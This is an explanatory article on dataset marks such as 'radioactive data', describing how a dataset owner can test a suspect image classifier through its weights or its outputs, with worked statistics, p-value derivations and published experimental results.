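# Verifying dataset marks through a model's outputs or through its parameters

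## What is a dataset mark, and what can a verifier see?

A dataset mark is a small, deliberate change to training samples, meant to leave a detectable trace in any machine-learning model trained on them. The dataset's owner makes the change before releasing the data and can later test a model for the trace. A parameter test, or white-box test, reads the model's weights. An output test, or black-box test, uses only what the model returns when queried.

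Suppose a photographer publishes 50,000 labelled pictures of birds, free for research but not for commercial use. A year later, a company starts selling a classifier, a program that names the bird in any photo a customer uploads. The photographer wants to know whether the company trained it on the pictures, but the company keeps its training data private and the classifier returns only names of birds. *SoK* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 27 papers, describes a similar case as standard, in which a person posts photos on a social network and a company collects them and sells access to the resulting model. Work on the problem picked up after 2020, when the press reported that Clearview AI had gathered more than three billion face images for a recognition system. Licences alone do little to prevent such use. *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking* (Li,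 Zhu and colleagues, 2022) observes that almost all released datasets forbid commercial use without permission, but that owners have had no good way to check for violations.

The photographer is the dataset owner, and the company is the model's owner. The verifier, who tests for the mark, is the dataset owner or a trusted third party, such as an expert working for a court. The company's classifier is the suspect model, and a clean model is one trained without marked samples. A marked sample is a picture that carries the mark, and its original is the same picture before marking. The marked fraction is the share of the training data that carries the mark.

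*On the Effectiveness of Dataset Watermarking in Adversarial Settings* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2022) describes a setting in which only the dataset owner knows the mark, the original samples, and which samples are marked. The model's owner has the whole published dataset and decides how to train on it. The verifier gets access to the suspect model as a customer, so which test is possible depends on whether its owner sells copies of the model or answers to queries.

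It also matters whether anyone is trying to defeat the test. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) designed *Radioactive data*, a method for marking images, only to trace where data went. They assume that whoever trains the model does nothing to counter the mark, and they concede that a close analysis of the model's features would probably reveal it. Their method is enough for a laboratory that wants to know whether a public test set leaked into its own training data, but proving ownership against an opponent is harder. Tekgul and Asokan assume an opponent who can discard suspicious samples, distort the rest and choose any model design. Such an opponent might even compare incoming queries with the published dataset and answer any matches at random.

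### Inside an image classifier

A typical image classifier has two parts, a feature extractor and a linear layer. The feature extractor is a large neural network that turns an image x into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). The linear layer has one weight vector wᵢ for each class i. For each class, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, wᵢ · φ(x), is the score, or logit, of class i, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

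Real feature vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple. Say the extractor turns a photo of a heron into (2, 1), and the weight vectors are (1, 1) for heron, (0.5, 1) for duck and (−1, 1) for owl. The logits are 3, 2 and −1. To get probabilities, the classifier raises e to each logit and divides each result by the sum of all three, which gives 0.72 for heron, 0.27 for duck and 0.01 for owl.

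Cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier did on one labelled image, and equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. The photo shows a heron, so the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. Had the true label been owl, the loss would have been about 4.33. A classifier that gave the true class a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training adjusts the weights in both parts of the network to lower the average loss on the training images. As a result, a model tends to have a lower loss on images it has trained on than on comparable images it has not, and most tests for training data start from this difference.

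### What each level of access shows

What a verifier can compute depends on how much of this arithmetic the company reveals. The table uses the heron photo to show five levels of disclosure.

| Access | What the verifier gets for the heron photo | What the verifier can compute |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | heron | whether the label is right; how much the photo can change before the label does |
| Top-k labels (here k = 2) | heron, duck | whether a chosen label is among the first k |
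| Full probabilities | 0.72, 0.27, 0.01 | the loss on any labelled image, and small differences in loss between two versions of an image |
| Logits | 3, 2, −1 | all of the above, plus the absolute size of the scores |
| Weights and gradients | the vector (2, 1), the three weight vectors and the whole extractor | all of the above, plus the direction of each weight vector and how the loss would respond to a change in any weight |

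Labels can reveal information about the training data even without confidence scores. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, sent altered copies of an image to a model and recorded how stable the label was. This stability was as good a guide to whether the image had been in the training data as the model's confidence scores, but measuring it takes many queries per image. With top-k labels, a verifier can count hits and compare them with the rate expected by chance. In a classifier with 1,000 classes, a label drawn at random falls among the top ten 1% of the time. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Data Taggants*, build their test on such counts.

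A verifier can learn more from probabilities than from labels alone. Li and colleagues mark a dataset by stamping a pattern on some samples so that models trained on the dataset associate the pattern with one chosen label. Their verifier can check whether a stamped image receives that label if the model returns only labels. With probabilities, the verifier can also measure how much the stamp raises the chosen label's probability, even when another label is still more probable. Logits add little if the probabilities are complete and unrounded, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

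Actual services do not always fit the ladder. Some sell only the feature extractor, so *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes a single output test that accepts feature vectors, probabilities or labels. Language-model services may return only text, or they may also return the log-probabilities of the most likely next words. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) relies on these log-probabilities and reports that interfaces from OpenAI and Google offer them. Papers also name the levels of access differently. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) classify access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", while Li and colleagues treat predicted probabilities as black-box. Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and training data.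 A verifier with the complete training data could search it for the bird pictures and would not need a mark.

Whoever holds the weights can run the model and obtain every output, so full access provides all the evidence that lesser access does. But a given parameter test is not necessarily better than a given output test. Tekgul and Asokan found cases where the output test for radioactive data succeeded and the parameter test failed.

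### How to read a test result

Suppose someone flips a coin 20 times and gets 15 heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in about 2.1% of such runs. This is the p-value, the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 14 heads, the p-value would be 5.8%. An observer who decides beforehand to call a coin biased when the p-value is 5% or less therefore needs at least 15 heads, and will wrongly call a fair coin biased in 2.1% of runs. That is the false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate. Power is the probability of detecting a biased coin. A coin that lands heads 75% of the time gives 15 or more heads in 62% of runs, but one that lands heads 60% of the time does so in only 13%, so a run with fewer than 15 heads is only weak evidence against a slight bias.

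In a test for a dataset mark, the null hypothesis is that the suspect model was not trained on marked data. A false alarm means accusing a company that never used the marked pictures. If only a small fraction of the training data is marked, the model may carry a trace that the test misses.

The p-values in this field are often tiny, so papers print their base-10 logarithms. A value of −1 means 0.1, and −2 means 0.01. The usual 5% threshold, which Tekgul and Asokan use, is about −1.3. The 15 heads come to −1.68. A sound test should give clean models p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sablayrolles and colleagues tried their parameter test on two ready-made clean models and got 0.15 and 0.51 (logarithms of −0.82 and −0.29). Neither is a false alarm, but two models are far too few to show that the spread is even.

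How far to trust an accusation depends on the number of suspects as well as the p-value, so a p-value of 0.02 does not mean there is a 2% chance that the company is innocent. If 1,000 classifiers were on the market and ten had been trained on the bird pictures, a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate would flag about eight of the ten and about 50 of the others. Only about one accusation in seven would be right. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about one of the nine flagged models would be a false positive. This is why Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, want researchers to judge such tests by their true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier methods had respectable average accuracy but did poorly by that standard.

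### Why mark the data at all

The photographer could leave the pictures unmarked and measure the classifier's loss on them. Researchers call this membership inference, which means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given sample was in its training data. But a low loss can have other causes. A sharp photo of a heron in profile resembles thousands of other heron photos, and any competent bird classifier will get it right with high confidence. *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a main source of false alarms and proposes subtracting the score that the same sample gets from reference models trained on similar data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, this raised the chance that a randomly chosen training sample outscores a randomly chosen outside sample from 0.676 to 0.731, where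 0.5 is guessing. On the much larger ImageNet collection, it rose only from 0.547 to 0.557. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) points out that the correction also introduces errors, because it raises the scores of some samples that their high loss had correctly identified as outside the training data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, tested whether unmarked training data can be detected under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. Their reference was the developer's original run, which was identical except for the replaced text; no real verifier would have so close a match. Even so, with one threshold for all kinds of text and a false-positive rate of 1%, their pre-specified score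 detected 3.8% of the inserted documents, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Detection was hard partly because training on some scientific papers raised the likelihood the model assigned to all scientific papers. Papers that were never inserted gained 0.042 per token in log-likelihood (natural log), more than the 0.023 that insertion itself added. Pooling evidence across documents helped a great deal, and 13 matched pairs were enough for 80% power at the 5% level. But that calculation needs a close reference model and comparable documents known to be outside the training data, and the photographer has neither.

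Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better scores will not fix this. To state a false-alarm rate, a verifier must know how the suspect model would have behaved without the data, and nobody outside the company can retrain it to find out. Comparing old pictures with ones published after the model was trained does not help, because the two sets may differ in other ways. Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts does not help either. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign the Potter version a higher probability, because so many other pages mention him. Near-copies cause a similar problem. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership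 Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score on unmarked data is not valid proof that a model used a particular record.

A mark solves the problem of the missing comparison because the owner can choose it at random. Suppose the photographer prepares 1,000 possible marks, draws one at random, publishes the pictures with that mark and keeps the other 999 private. The verifier then ranks all 1,000 by how strongly the suspect model responds to each. If the model was not trained on the pictures, its training did not depend on the draw, so the published mark ranks in the top ten with a probability of at most 10 in 1,000. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result that if a test flags a model when the published mark ranks in the top k of N equally likely candidates, its false-alarm rate is at most k/N. The verifier doesn't need to know anything about the company's data or training method.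 A heron photo that is easy for the model doesn't bias the ranking, since it is about equally easy under every candidate mark. The argument requires that the draw be truly random and that the mark not influence other material the company may have collected. A visible logo that other people copied would fail the second condition.

The photographer has to do all this before publishing, so the method can't protect pictures already in circulation. A random draw also controls only false alarms. The test's power to detect a mark depends on whether the mark survives training. Sablayrolles and colleagues explain that an ordinary image watermark does not, because a network ignores patterns that don't help it tell the classes apart. Their radioactive data gives each class its own secret shift in feature space, so the mark is correlated with the label and learning it helps the classifier.

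## How does the test on a model's parameters work?

In radioactive data, the secret shift in each class's features leaves a trace in the last layer of a classifier, and a verifier who has the weights can measure it. The photographer first draws one carrier for each species of bird. The carrier for class i, written uᵢ, is a random direction in feature space, stored as a vector of length 1. All directions must be equally likely, so for a network with 512 features, the photographer can draw 512 numbers from a standard bell curve and divide each by the length of the whole vector. The photographer keeps the carriers secret and draws them independently of the pictures.

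### From a carrier to changed pixels

Features exist only inside a network, so the photographer has to move them indirectly, by changing pixels. This takes a marker model, a ready-trained network whose feature extractor, φ₀, the photographer can run. Sablayrolles and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers and 512 features. For an image x whose class has the carrier u, they searched for the marked version x̃ that makes this sum as small as possible:

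−(φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)) · u + λ₁‖x̃ − x‖ + λ₂‖φ₀(x̃) − φ₀(x)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The first term falls as the features move along the carrier, the second grows with the change to the pixels, and the third grows with the distance the features move in any direction. The weights were λ₁ = 0.0005 and λ₂ = 0.01. Moving the features one unit along the carrier therefore lowers the sum by 0.99, minus whatever the second term adds, while moving them sideways only raises it. The change to any single colour value also had a hard limit R of 10 levels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

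The search uses gradient descent, the method that also trains networks, but it changes the pixels and keeps the marker model's weights fixed. At each step, a program calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum. It then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the sum and pulls back any that have gone past the limit. Every ten steps, it rounds the values to whole numbers, as an image file requires. Researchers use much the same method to make adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier gets them wrong. However, a marked photo of a heron still looks like a heron and keeps its correct label.

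The marked images had an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, a standard measure of image quality. At that level, each colour value typically changes by about two levels, which is invisible to the naked eye. In the sample images, the marks showed only after the researchers amplified them fivefold.

Training programs usually cut out a random part of a picture and resize it each time they feed it to the network, a practice known as data augmentation. A mark that worked only on the full picture might not survive this, so Sablayrolles and colleagues minimised the average of the sum over many random crops.

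### How training turns the weights

In the simplest case, the company reuses the marker model's feature extractor unchanged and trains only the linear layer. The classifier in the earlier example gave a heron photo a probability of 0.72 for the right class, which is 0.28 short of 1. One training step on this photo therefore adds a small multiple of 0.28 φ(x) to the heron weight vector. If the mark has changed φ(x) to φ(x) + αu, where α is the strength of the mark, the same step also adds a little of u. The rest of the feature vector varies between heron photos, but u is the same in all the marked ones, so its contributions add up. Duck photos do not cancel them because their carrier points in an unrelated direction.

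After training, the heron weight vector w should therefore lean towards the heron carrier u. The verifier measures this with the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is u · w divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The classifier's weight vector can shift toward the carrier without disturbing what the classifier has learned about birds. Sablayrolles and colleagues split weight vectors from this simple case into a part along the clean model's weight vector, a part along the carrier, and a remainder, which was small. Even when half of the training data carried the mark, the cosine between the new weight vector and the clean one was about 0.6.

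### How large a cosine can arise by chance?

Two unrelated directions are almost never exactly perpendicular, so chance alone can produce a small positive cosine. The verifier needs to know how large such a cosine is likely to be. Under the null hypothesis, the carrier is a random direction that had no influence on w, which is enough to calculate the cosine's exact distribution.

If we rotate the coordinates so that w points along the first axis, the carrier is still equally likely to point in any direction, and its cosine with w is its first entry, u₁. The values u₁ and −u₁ are equally likely, so the mean is 0. The squares of all d entries add up to 1 and have the same average, so the average of u₁² is 1/d, which is the variance of the cosine. For d = 512, the standard deviation is the square root of 1/512, or about 0.044. This agrees with the measured cosine between a clean weight vector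 and a carrier, which was typically about 0.04.

The p-value requires the whole distribution. Since the carrier comes from d bell-curve numbers, u₁² is the square of one such number divided by the sum of the squares of all d. A ratio of this kind follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (d − 1)/2. The regularised incomplete beta function, I(x; a, b), gives the probability that a quantity with a beta distribution is at most x. The probability that a cosine is at least τ in size, whatever its sign, is therefore one minus this function at τ². By symmetry, half of these cases are positive, so for τ ≥ 0:

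p = ½ [1 − I(τ²; ½, (d − 1)/2)]

The p-value should be 0.5 for a cosine of 0 and 0 for a cosine of 1. In the preprint of February 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues printed only I(τ²; ½, (d − 1)/2), without subtracting it from one or halving it. That formula gives a p-value of 1 for a perfect match with the carrier and 0 for no match. The conference version of July 2020 lists the two parameters in the opposite order, which matches an equivalent form of the correct formula, ½ I(1 − τ²; (d − 1)/2, ½).

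The reasoning is the same as for the photographer who drew one mark out of 1,000, except that the candidates are now all possible directions and the test uses geometry instead of a ranking.

### Pooling the evidence from many classes

Suppose the suspect model has 512 features and the cosine is 0.03 in every class. This is well within one standard deviation of zero, and the p-value for a single class is about 0.25, which is too little evidence to accuse a company. But if the cosine is positive across many classes, chance becomes a poor explanation.

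Sablayrolles and colleagues combine the p-values from the classes using Fisher's method. The verifier adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. Under the null hypothesis, the result for k classes follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 2k and a standard deviation of 2√k. The combined p-value is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is at least as large as the observed result.

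In the example, each class contributes 2.78. Ten classes give a total of 27.8, where chance would give an average of 20 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so the combined p-value is about 0.11. With 100 classes, the total is 278, where chance would give an average of 200 with a standard deviation of only 20, so the combined p-value is about 0.0002. The trace in each class is no stronger, but chance fluctuations partly cancel out over more classes. With 1,000 classes, even a cosine of 0.02 in each would give a combined p-value of about 0.0001.

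Fisher's method is valid only if the p-values are independent under the null hypothesis. They meet this condition even though a classifier's weight vectors are not independent, since herons and ducks share many features. The photographer drew the carriers independently, so the cosines are independent for any fixed set of weight vectors.

The method responds most to a few very small p-values and is less sensitive to a faint trace spread evenly over the classes. If the verifier instead averaged the ten cosines of 0.03, the standard deviation of the average under chance would be 0.014 and the p-value about 0.016, so the same ten cosines would count as a detection at the 5% level. But a verifier has to choose the method before seeing the result, because picking the smaller of two p-values would raise the false-alarm rate.

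### When the suspect model has its own features

A company will often train the whole network from scratch, including a new feature extractor φₜ. The new features need not match those of the marker model, because two networks can extract the same information but store it in a different order or on a different scale. A direct comparison between the new weight vectors and the carriers would therefore miss the trace.

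Suppose a marker model has two features, a and b, and a suspect model computes the same two but stores them as (2b, 2a). If the heron carrier is (1, 0) and the suspect's heron weight vector is (0.1, 0.9), their cosine is only 0.11. But the suspect's heron score is 0.1 × 2b + 0.9 × 2a = 1.8a + 0.2b, so in the marker model's terms the weight vector is (1.8, 0.2), and its cosine with the carrier is 0.99.

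Alignment does this translation for real networks, where the correspondence is only approximate. The verifier runs both extractors on the same held-out images and fits a matrix M that predicts the suspect's features from the marker's:

φₜ(x) ≈ M φ₀(x)

The fit minimises the average squared error. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the suspect's weight vectors. The suspect's scores are W φₜ(x), which is approximately W M φ₀(x), so each row of WM is one of the suspect's weight vectors expressed in the marker model's features. The verifier computes the cosine between row i of WM and the carrier uᵢ, converts it to a p-value and pools the classes as before. The two networks do not need the same number of features, because the rows of WM always have as many entries as the carriers.

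The map should predict the suspect's features from the marker's. The preprint by Sablayrolles and colleagues fits it in the opposite direction, but then multiplies by W as if the direction were correct. If one of the suspect's features were ten times as large as its counterpart, the correct map would multiply the weight on it by ten, while the reversed map would divide it by ten. The conference version is consistent. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that rewrote the method as *radioactive lab*, warns that hard-coded file paths will stop the official code from running. Anyone who reuses either program should check which way it fits the map before trusting its p-values.

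Sablayrolles and colleagues state that the p-value formula still holds after alignment only if, under the null hypothesis, the carriers are independent of W, M and both extractors. They met this condition by fitting M on unmarked images from the validation set, the part of a dataset that developers set aside for checking a model. A poor fit then weakens the test without causing extra false alarms, because a random carrier is no more likely to resemble a badly translated weight vector than a well translated one. If the verifier fitted M on marked images instead, M would contain information about the carriers. A clean model might then show high cosines, and the formula would no longer give the test's false-alarm rate.

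### Results on ImageNet and Places205

Sablayrolles and colleagues ran their main experiments on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million photos in 1,000 classes. When they kept the marker model's extractor and retrained only the linear layer, the test gave very strong evidence that marked images had been used in training. With 1% of the images marked, the logarithm of the p-value was −38 in runs with random crops and below −150 with centre crops, which use the middle of each picture.

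Training the whole network from scratch is a harder case for the test and closer to what a company would do. The table gives the logarithms of the p-values for such networks, by the fraction of the data that was marked. The marker model was always a ResNet-18.

| Suspect model | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, random crops | −4.85 | −12.63 | −48.8 | below −150 | – |
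| ResNet-18 on ImageNet, centre crops | −1.07 | −2.09 | −8.79 | −26.18 | – |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | −6.90 | −12.30 | −50.22 | −131.09 | below −150 |
| DenseNet-121 on ImageNet | −5.39 | −11.63 | −41.24 | −138.36 | below −150 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | −2.14 | −4.49 | −13.01 | −33.28 | −106.56 |
| ResNet-18 on Places205 | – | – | – | −3.30 | −8.14 |

Marking 1% of the images means marking about 13 per class. With random crops, this gave a p-value of about 1 in 70,000. With centre crops, the p-value was 0.085, which is not a detection at the 5% level, so the paper's main result depends on the cropping. The preprint's conjecture is that random crops help because they give the network many different-looking views of an image, but the features of all these views lean towards the same carrier.

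The test also worked on networks whose design differed from the marker model's. ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 gave p-values close to those of ResNet-18 with random crops. The trace was clearly weaker in VGG-16, an older design, though its p-value at 1% was still about 0.007. A linear map between two sets of features is evidently enough to transfer the trace from one to the other, at least among these networks.

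Sablayrolles and colleagues class the ImageNet runs as a case in which the owner knows the rest of the training data, which the photographer could not. To test a case without that knowledge, they used a marker model trained on ImageNet to mark images from Places205, a collection of 2.4 million pictures of 205 types of scene. With 10% of the data marked, the p-value was about 0.0005. This is still strong evidence, but much weaker than on ImageNet, where the logarithm of the p-value was below −150 with the same fraction marked. Places205 also has only about a fifth as many classes to pool, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the weakening comes from the less suitable marker model.

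The researchers also compared the marks with other ways of tracing data. An ordinary image watermark gave a p-value of only 0.001, even when every training image carried it. A visible noise pattern blended into one class made the model more confident on images with the pattern in about 90% of cases, but any random noise had the same effect, so the test could not show that anyone had used a particular dataset.

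Membership inference on unmarked images was a stronger baseline. It correctly flagged about 70% of the training images and wrongly flagged about 38% of the held-out ones. Pooled over many images, this gave logarithms of −1.5, −6.9, −24.6 and −65.4 at marked fractions of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. At every fraction, the random-crop marks did better than this and the centre-crop marks did worse. The comparison favours membership inference, however, because it used 50,000 images that came from the same source as the training data and were known not to have been used in training.

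Marking the data reduced accuracy only slightly. The clean ResNet-18 classified 69.6% of the test images correctly, varying by about 0.1 percentage points between training runs. In the random-crop runs from scratch, accuracy fell by 0.09 points with 1% of the data marked, 0.65 with 2%, 0.24 with 5% and 0.43 with 10%. In its announcement of the method, *Using 'radioactive data' to detect if a dataset was used for training*, Facebook AI described the marks as having no impact on accuracy. This is fair for 1%, but the losses at the higher percentages exceed the normal variation. Facebook AI also called the marks extremely difficult to detect or remove, although the paper's claim of resilience covers only companies that are not trying to remove them.

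The trace was stronger in classes that the model found difficult. Across classes, accuracy was negatively correlated with the cosine with the carrier (p = 0.00004). Sablayrolles and colleagues had expected this, since a mark that goes with the label is most useful where the other features are least informative. The result also fits the training rule. Once a model gives the right class a probability close to 1, further photos hardly change its weights, so an easy class picks up less of the carrier. The effect is modest, since a p-value of that size over 1,000 classes corresponds to a correlation of only about −0.13.

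These experiments measure power far better than they measure false alarms. They include only two clean models, the ready-made ones mentioned earlier, so the argument for the false-alarm rate depends on the random carriers and the independence condition.

Later work has reproduced the detections on smaller datasets. Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023), in *Mendata*, marked 10% of the training images in CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and in a 50-class subset of TinyImageNet. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-18 20 times, drawing new carriers for each run. At the 5% level, the parameter test detected the marks in all 20 runs on CIFAR-100 and in 19 of 20 on TinyImageNet. They left out CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, because earlier work had found the method less effective on datasets with so few classes.

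## How does the test on a model's outputs work?

When a company sells only a classifier's answers, a verifier can't compare the carriers with the classifier's weights. Sablayrolles and colleagues' output test instead uses the unpublished original of each marked picture, which the photographer still has. The verifier sends both versions of each picture to the suspect model and compares the losses. A lower loss on the marked versions suggests that the model trained on them. Comparing two versions of the same picture mostly cancels out how difficult that picture is for the model.

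The loss gap is the suspect model's average loss on the originals minus its average loss on the marked versions. For n pictures with originals xᵢ, marked versions x̃ᵢ and true classes cᵢ, Tekgul and Asokan write it in this form, where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss:

gap = (1/n) Σ [ℓ(xᵢ, cᵢ) − ℓ(x̃ᵢ, cᵢ)]

A gap above zero suggests that the model was trained on marked data. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability, each pair contributes ln(marked probability ÷ original probability). The table shows the probability that two classifiers give to the true class for three invented pairs. One classifier was trained on the marked pictures and the other was not.

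| Picture | Marked-data model: original, marked | Contribution | Clean model: original, marked | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.105 | 0.72, 0.66 | −0.087 |
| Duck | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.182 | 0.50, 0.45 | −0.105 |
| Owl | 0.90, 0.88 | −0.022 | 0.90, 0.91 | 0.011 |
| Loss gap (average) | | 0.088 | | −0.060 |

Three pairs are far too few for a real test, because one hard picture can reverse the result. Suppose a fourth picture is badly lit, and the first model assigns its true class a probability of 0.02 in the original version and 0.01 in the marked version. That pair would contribute −0.693, lowering the gap from 0.088 to −0.107.

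### Why the mark changes the loss

Training on marked pictures lowers the model's loss on them in two ways. First, the model fits the pictures it trains on, including accidental details of their pixels, and those were the marked versions, not the originals. Second, the model learns the carrier u. If the company reuses the marker model's feature extractor, a mark of strength α changes a heron photo's score by α(w · u), where w is the heron weight vector. This change becomes positive as training turns w towards u.

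The loss falls less when the model already gives the true class a high probability. If that probability is p, a small rise in the class's score lowers the loss by about (1 − p) times that rise. For the heron photo, where p is 0.72, a rise of 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.03. For a photo where p is 0.99, the same rise lowers it by only 0.001, so photos like this add almost nothing to the gap.

In a clean model, w doesn't tend to align with u, so the mark raises the right score about as often as it lowers it. But a drop in the score increases the loss more than an equal rise reduces it. If the heron score rises by 1, the loss falls from 0.33 to 0.13, but if the score drops by 1, the loss climbs to 0.72. The average of the two is 0.43, which is higher than the 0.33 without the mark. A clean model therefore usually does worse on the marked versions and has a negative gap.

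Clean models trained on the originals tend to do worse on the marked versions for a second reason, which is that they have fitted the originals' exact pixels. Tekgul and Asokan tested eight such models and found gaps from −0.17 to −3.43. If a company never used the pictures in any form, its model would lack this second effect, so the gap should be closer to zero. The results from the eight models may therefore understate the likelihood of a false alarm for such a company.

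### How much marked data did ImageNet need?

The gap turns positive only if the benefit of training on the marks outweighs the harm from the disturbance. Sablayrolles and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the loss gap reveals marked data when at least 20% of the pictures (about 256,000) are marked. With smaller fractions, the models did better on the originals, as clean models do. The parameter test worked with 1% marked, or about 13,000 pictures.

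Detection may require more than 20% of the data to be marked. The preprint's text says that detection is possible at 20%, but its graph caption puts the gap at around 0 at that level. Both statements can be true if the gap changes from negative to positive at roughly 20%. Even then, a verifier who found a gap of about zero could not accuse anyone, because the paper's rule requires a positive gap.

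A negative gap could still be evidence if the verifier knew the normal range of gaps for comparable clean models. If those models had gaps near −0.06, a suspect's −0.02 would stand out, but a threshold of zero would miss it. To find that range, the photographer would have to train or obtain a set of clean bird classifiers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Radioactive Feedback*, calibrate a different output test this way, by ranking the suspect against a fixed pool of models trained without the marked signal.

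### Why the gap has no p-value

The loss gap was published without a p-value. In the preprint's introduction, Sablayrolles and colleagues aim to provide one for both kinds of access, but in the conference version they concede that there is "no rigorous hypothesis testing for this use case". Tekgul and Asokan also note that the output test has no statistical guarantee.

A paired t-test, which compares the average difference between the two versions with the random variation from pair to pair, tests the wrong null hypothesis. It assumes that the average gap is zero, whereas the verifier needs to assume that the suspect did not train on marked data. A model that was not trained on marked data could still have a gap above zero. Suppose the marks happened to make the pictures slightly easier for an innocent company's classifier, giving a true gap of 0.001. If the differences for individual pairs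 had a standard deviation of 0.1, a test on 100,000 pairs would typically give a p-value of about 0.0008, and more pairs would make the false accusation look even stronger.

Bouaziz and colleagues object on the same grounds to the p-values of backdoor marks that use a stamped pattern. The tests assume that an honest model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, but nobody has proved this or justified the threshold. A threshold is especially hard to choose for the loss gap because, as *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark* (2022) points out, losses can differ greatly between datasets. That paper instead uses the change in the true class's probability, which is always on a scale from 0 to 1.

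That scale doesn't determine where to put the threshold. In one CIFAR-10 control case that should have been negative, the method's p-value was about 10⁻⁸ with no margin, 0.005 with a margin of 0.1 and 0.13 with a margin of 0.15. Other output tests control the false-alarm rate by design, including the one in *A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024).

### Training a student and testing its weights

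Sablayrolles and colleagues also describe an indirect route that does give a p-value. The verifier queries the suspect model with many images, records the full probabilities, and trains a new network, the student, to reproduce them, a process called distillation. The verifier can inspect the student's weights, so it can align the student's features with the marker model's and run the cosine test on the student.

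In a common form of distillation, the student's training minimises this loss on each image, where qⱼ is the suspect's probability for class j and sⱼ is the student's:

−Σ qⱼ ln sⱼ

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so to minimize it the student has to reproduce small differences in the suspect's probabilities as well as its top-ranked classes. Suppose two unmarked heron photos are nearly the same, but the features of one contain slightly more of the heron carrier. A suspect trained on marked data might give that photo a heron probability of 0.74 and the other 0.72. One such pair means little, but over many images the student can match these differences only if its own heron weights also lean towards the carrier.

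The images in the queries should be unmarked. A clean classifier would still recognise most marked herons as herons, so a student trained on its answers would repeatedly be given the heron carrier with a high heron probability, and would learn the connection from the queries. The cosine test could then give a false positive for a company that never used marked data. With unmarked queries, the student's training can depend on the carriers only if the suspect trained on marked data, so the p-value formula still holds.

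The table compares the students with models that the researchers tested directly. All are ResNet-18 models on ImageNet. The figures are base-10 logarithms of p-values, and the direct results are for random crops.

| Marked fraction | Weights of the suspect | Weights of the student |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.85 | −1.58 |
| 2% | −12.63 | −3.07 |
| 5% | −48.8 | −13.60 |
| 10% | below −150 | −34.22 |
| 20% | – | −137.42 |

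When 1% of the pictures were marked, the student's p-value was about 0.026, which passes the 5% significance threshold but would be weak evidence for an accusation. When 2% were marked, it was below 0.001. The evidence was always weaker than in the direct test. The student's result with 5% marked was slightly stronger than the direct result with 2% marked, so testing through a student weakened the evidence about as much as marking somewhat less than half as many pictures would have.

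With many queries and full probabilities, output access recovered much of what the parameters showed. The outputs therefore contained enough information to detect the mark at low marked fractions, where the loss gap failed. The gap reduces each pair of answers to a single difference in loss, in which the harm from the disturbance works against the effect of the carrier. With the student's weights, the verifier can look for the carrier itself.

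The preprint doesn't specify which images the researchers used for distillation. If these included marked training pictures, part of the trace may have come from the queries. The table also doesn't include a student of a clean model, which would have been a useful check.

### What fewer or less detailed answers cost

The student route requires many queries, which Bouaziz and colleagues criticise. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume unlimited access to the suspect model. Querying it once for each ImageNet training picture would take about 1.28 million queries. A student is usually trained with 90 passes over the data and a new random crop each time, so sending every crop to the suspect would take about 115 million. The loss gap needs only two queries per pair, or 2,000 for 1,000 pairs.

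The number of pairs needed depends on the size of the gap. If the contributions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a verifier needs about four pairs to put an average gap of 0.1 two standard errors above zero, but 400 pairs for a gap of 0.01. In Tekgul and Asokan's experiments on CIFAR-10, 50 pairs were enough when 10% of the data was marked, and fewer than ten were enough when 20% was marked. The test gave no p-value, so "enough" meant only that the gap was reliably positive. The suspect models in these experiments were unauthorised copies of models trained on the marked data.

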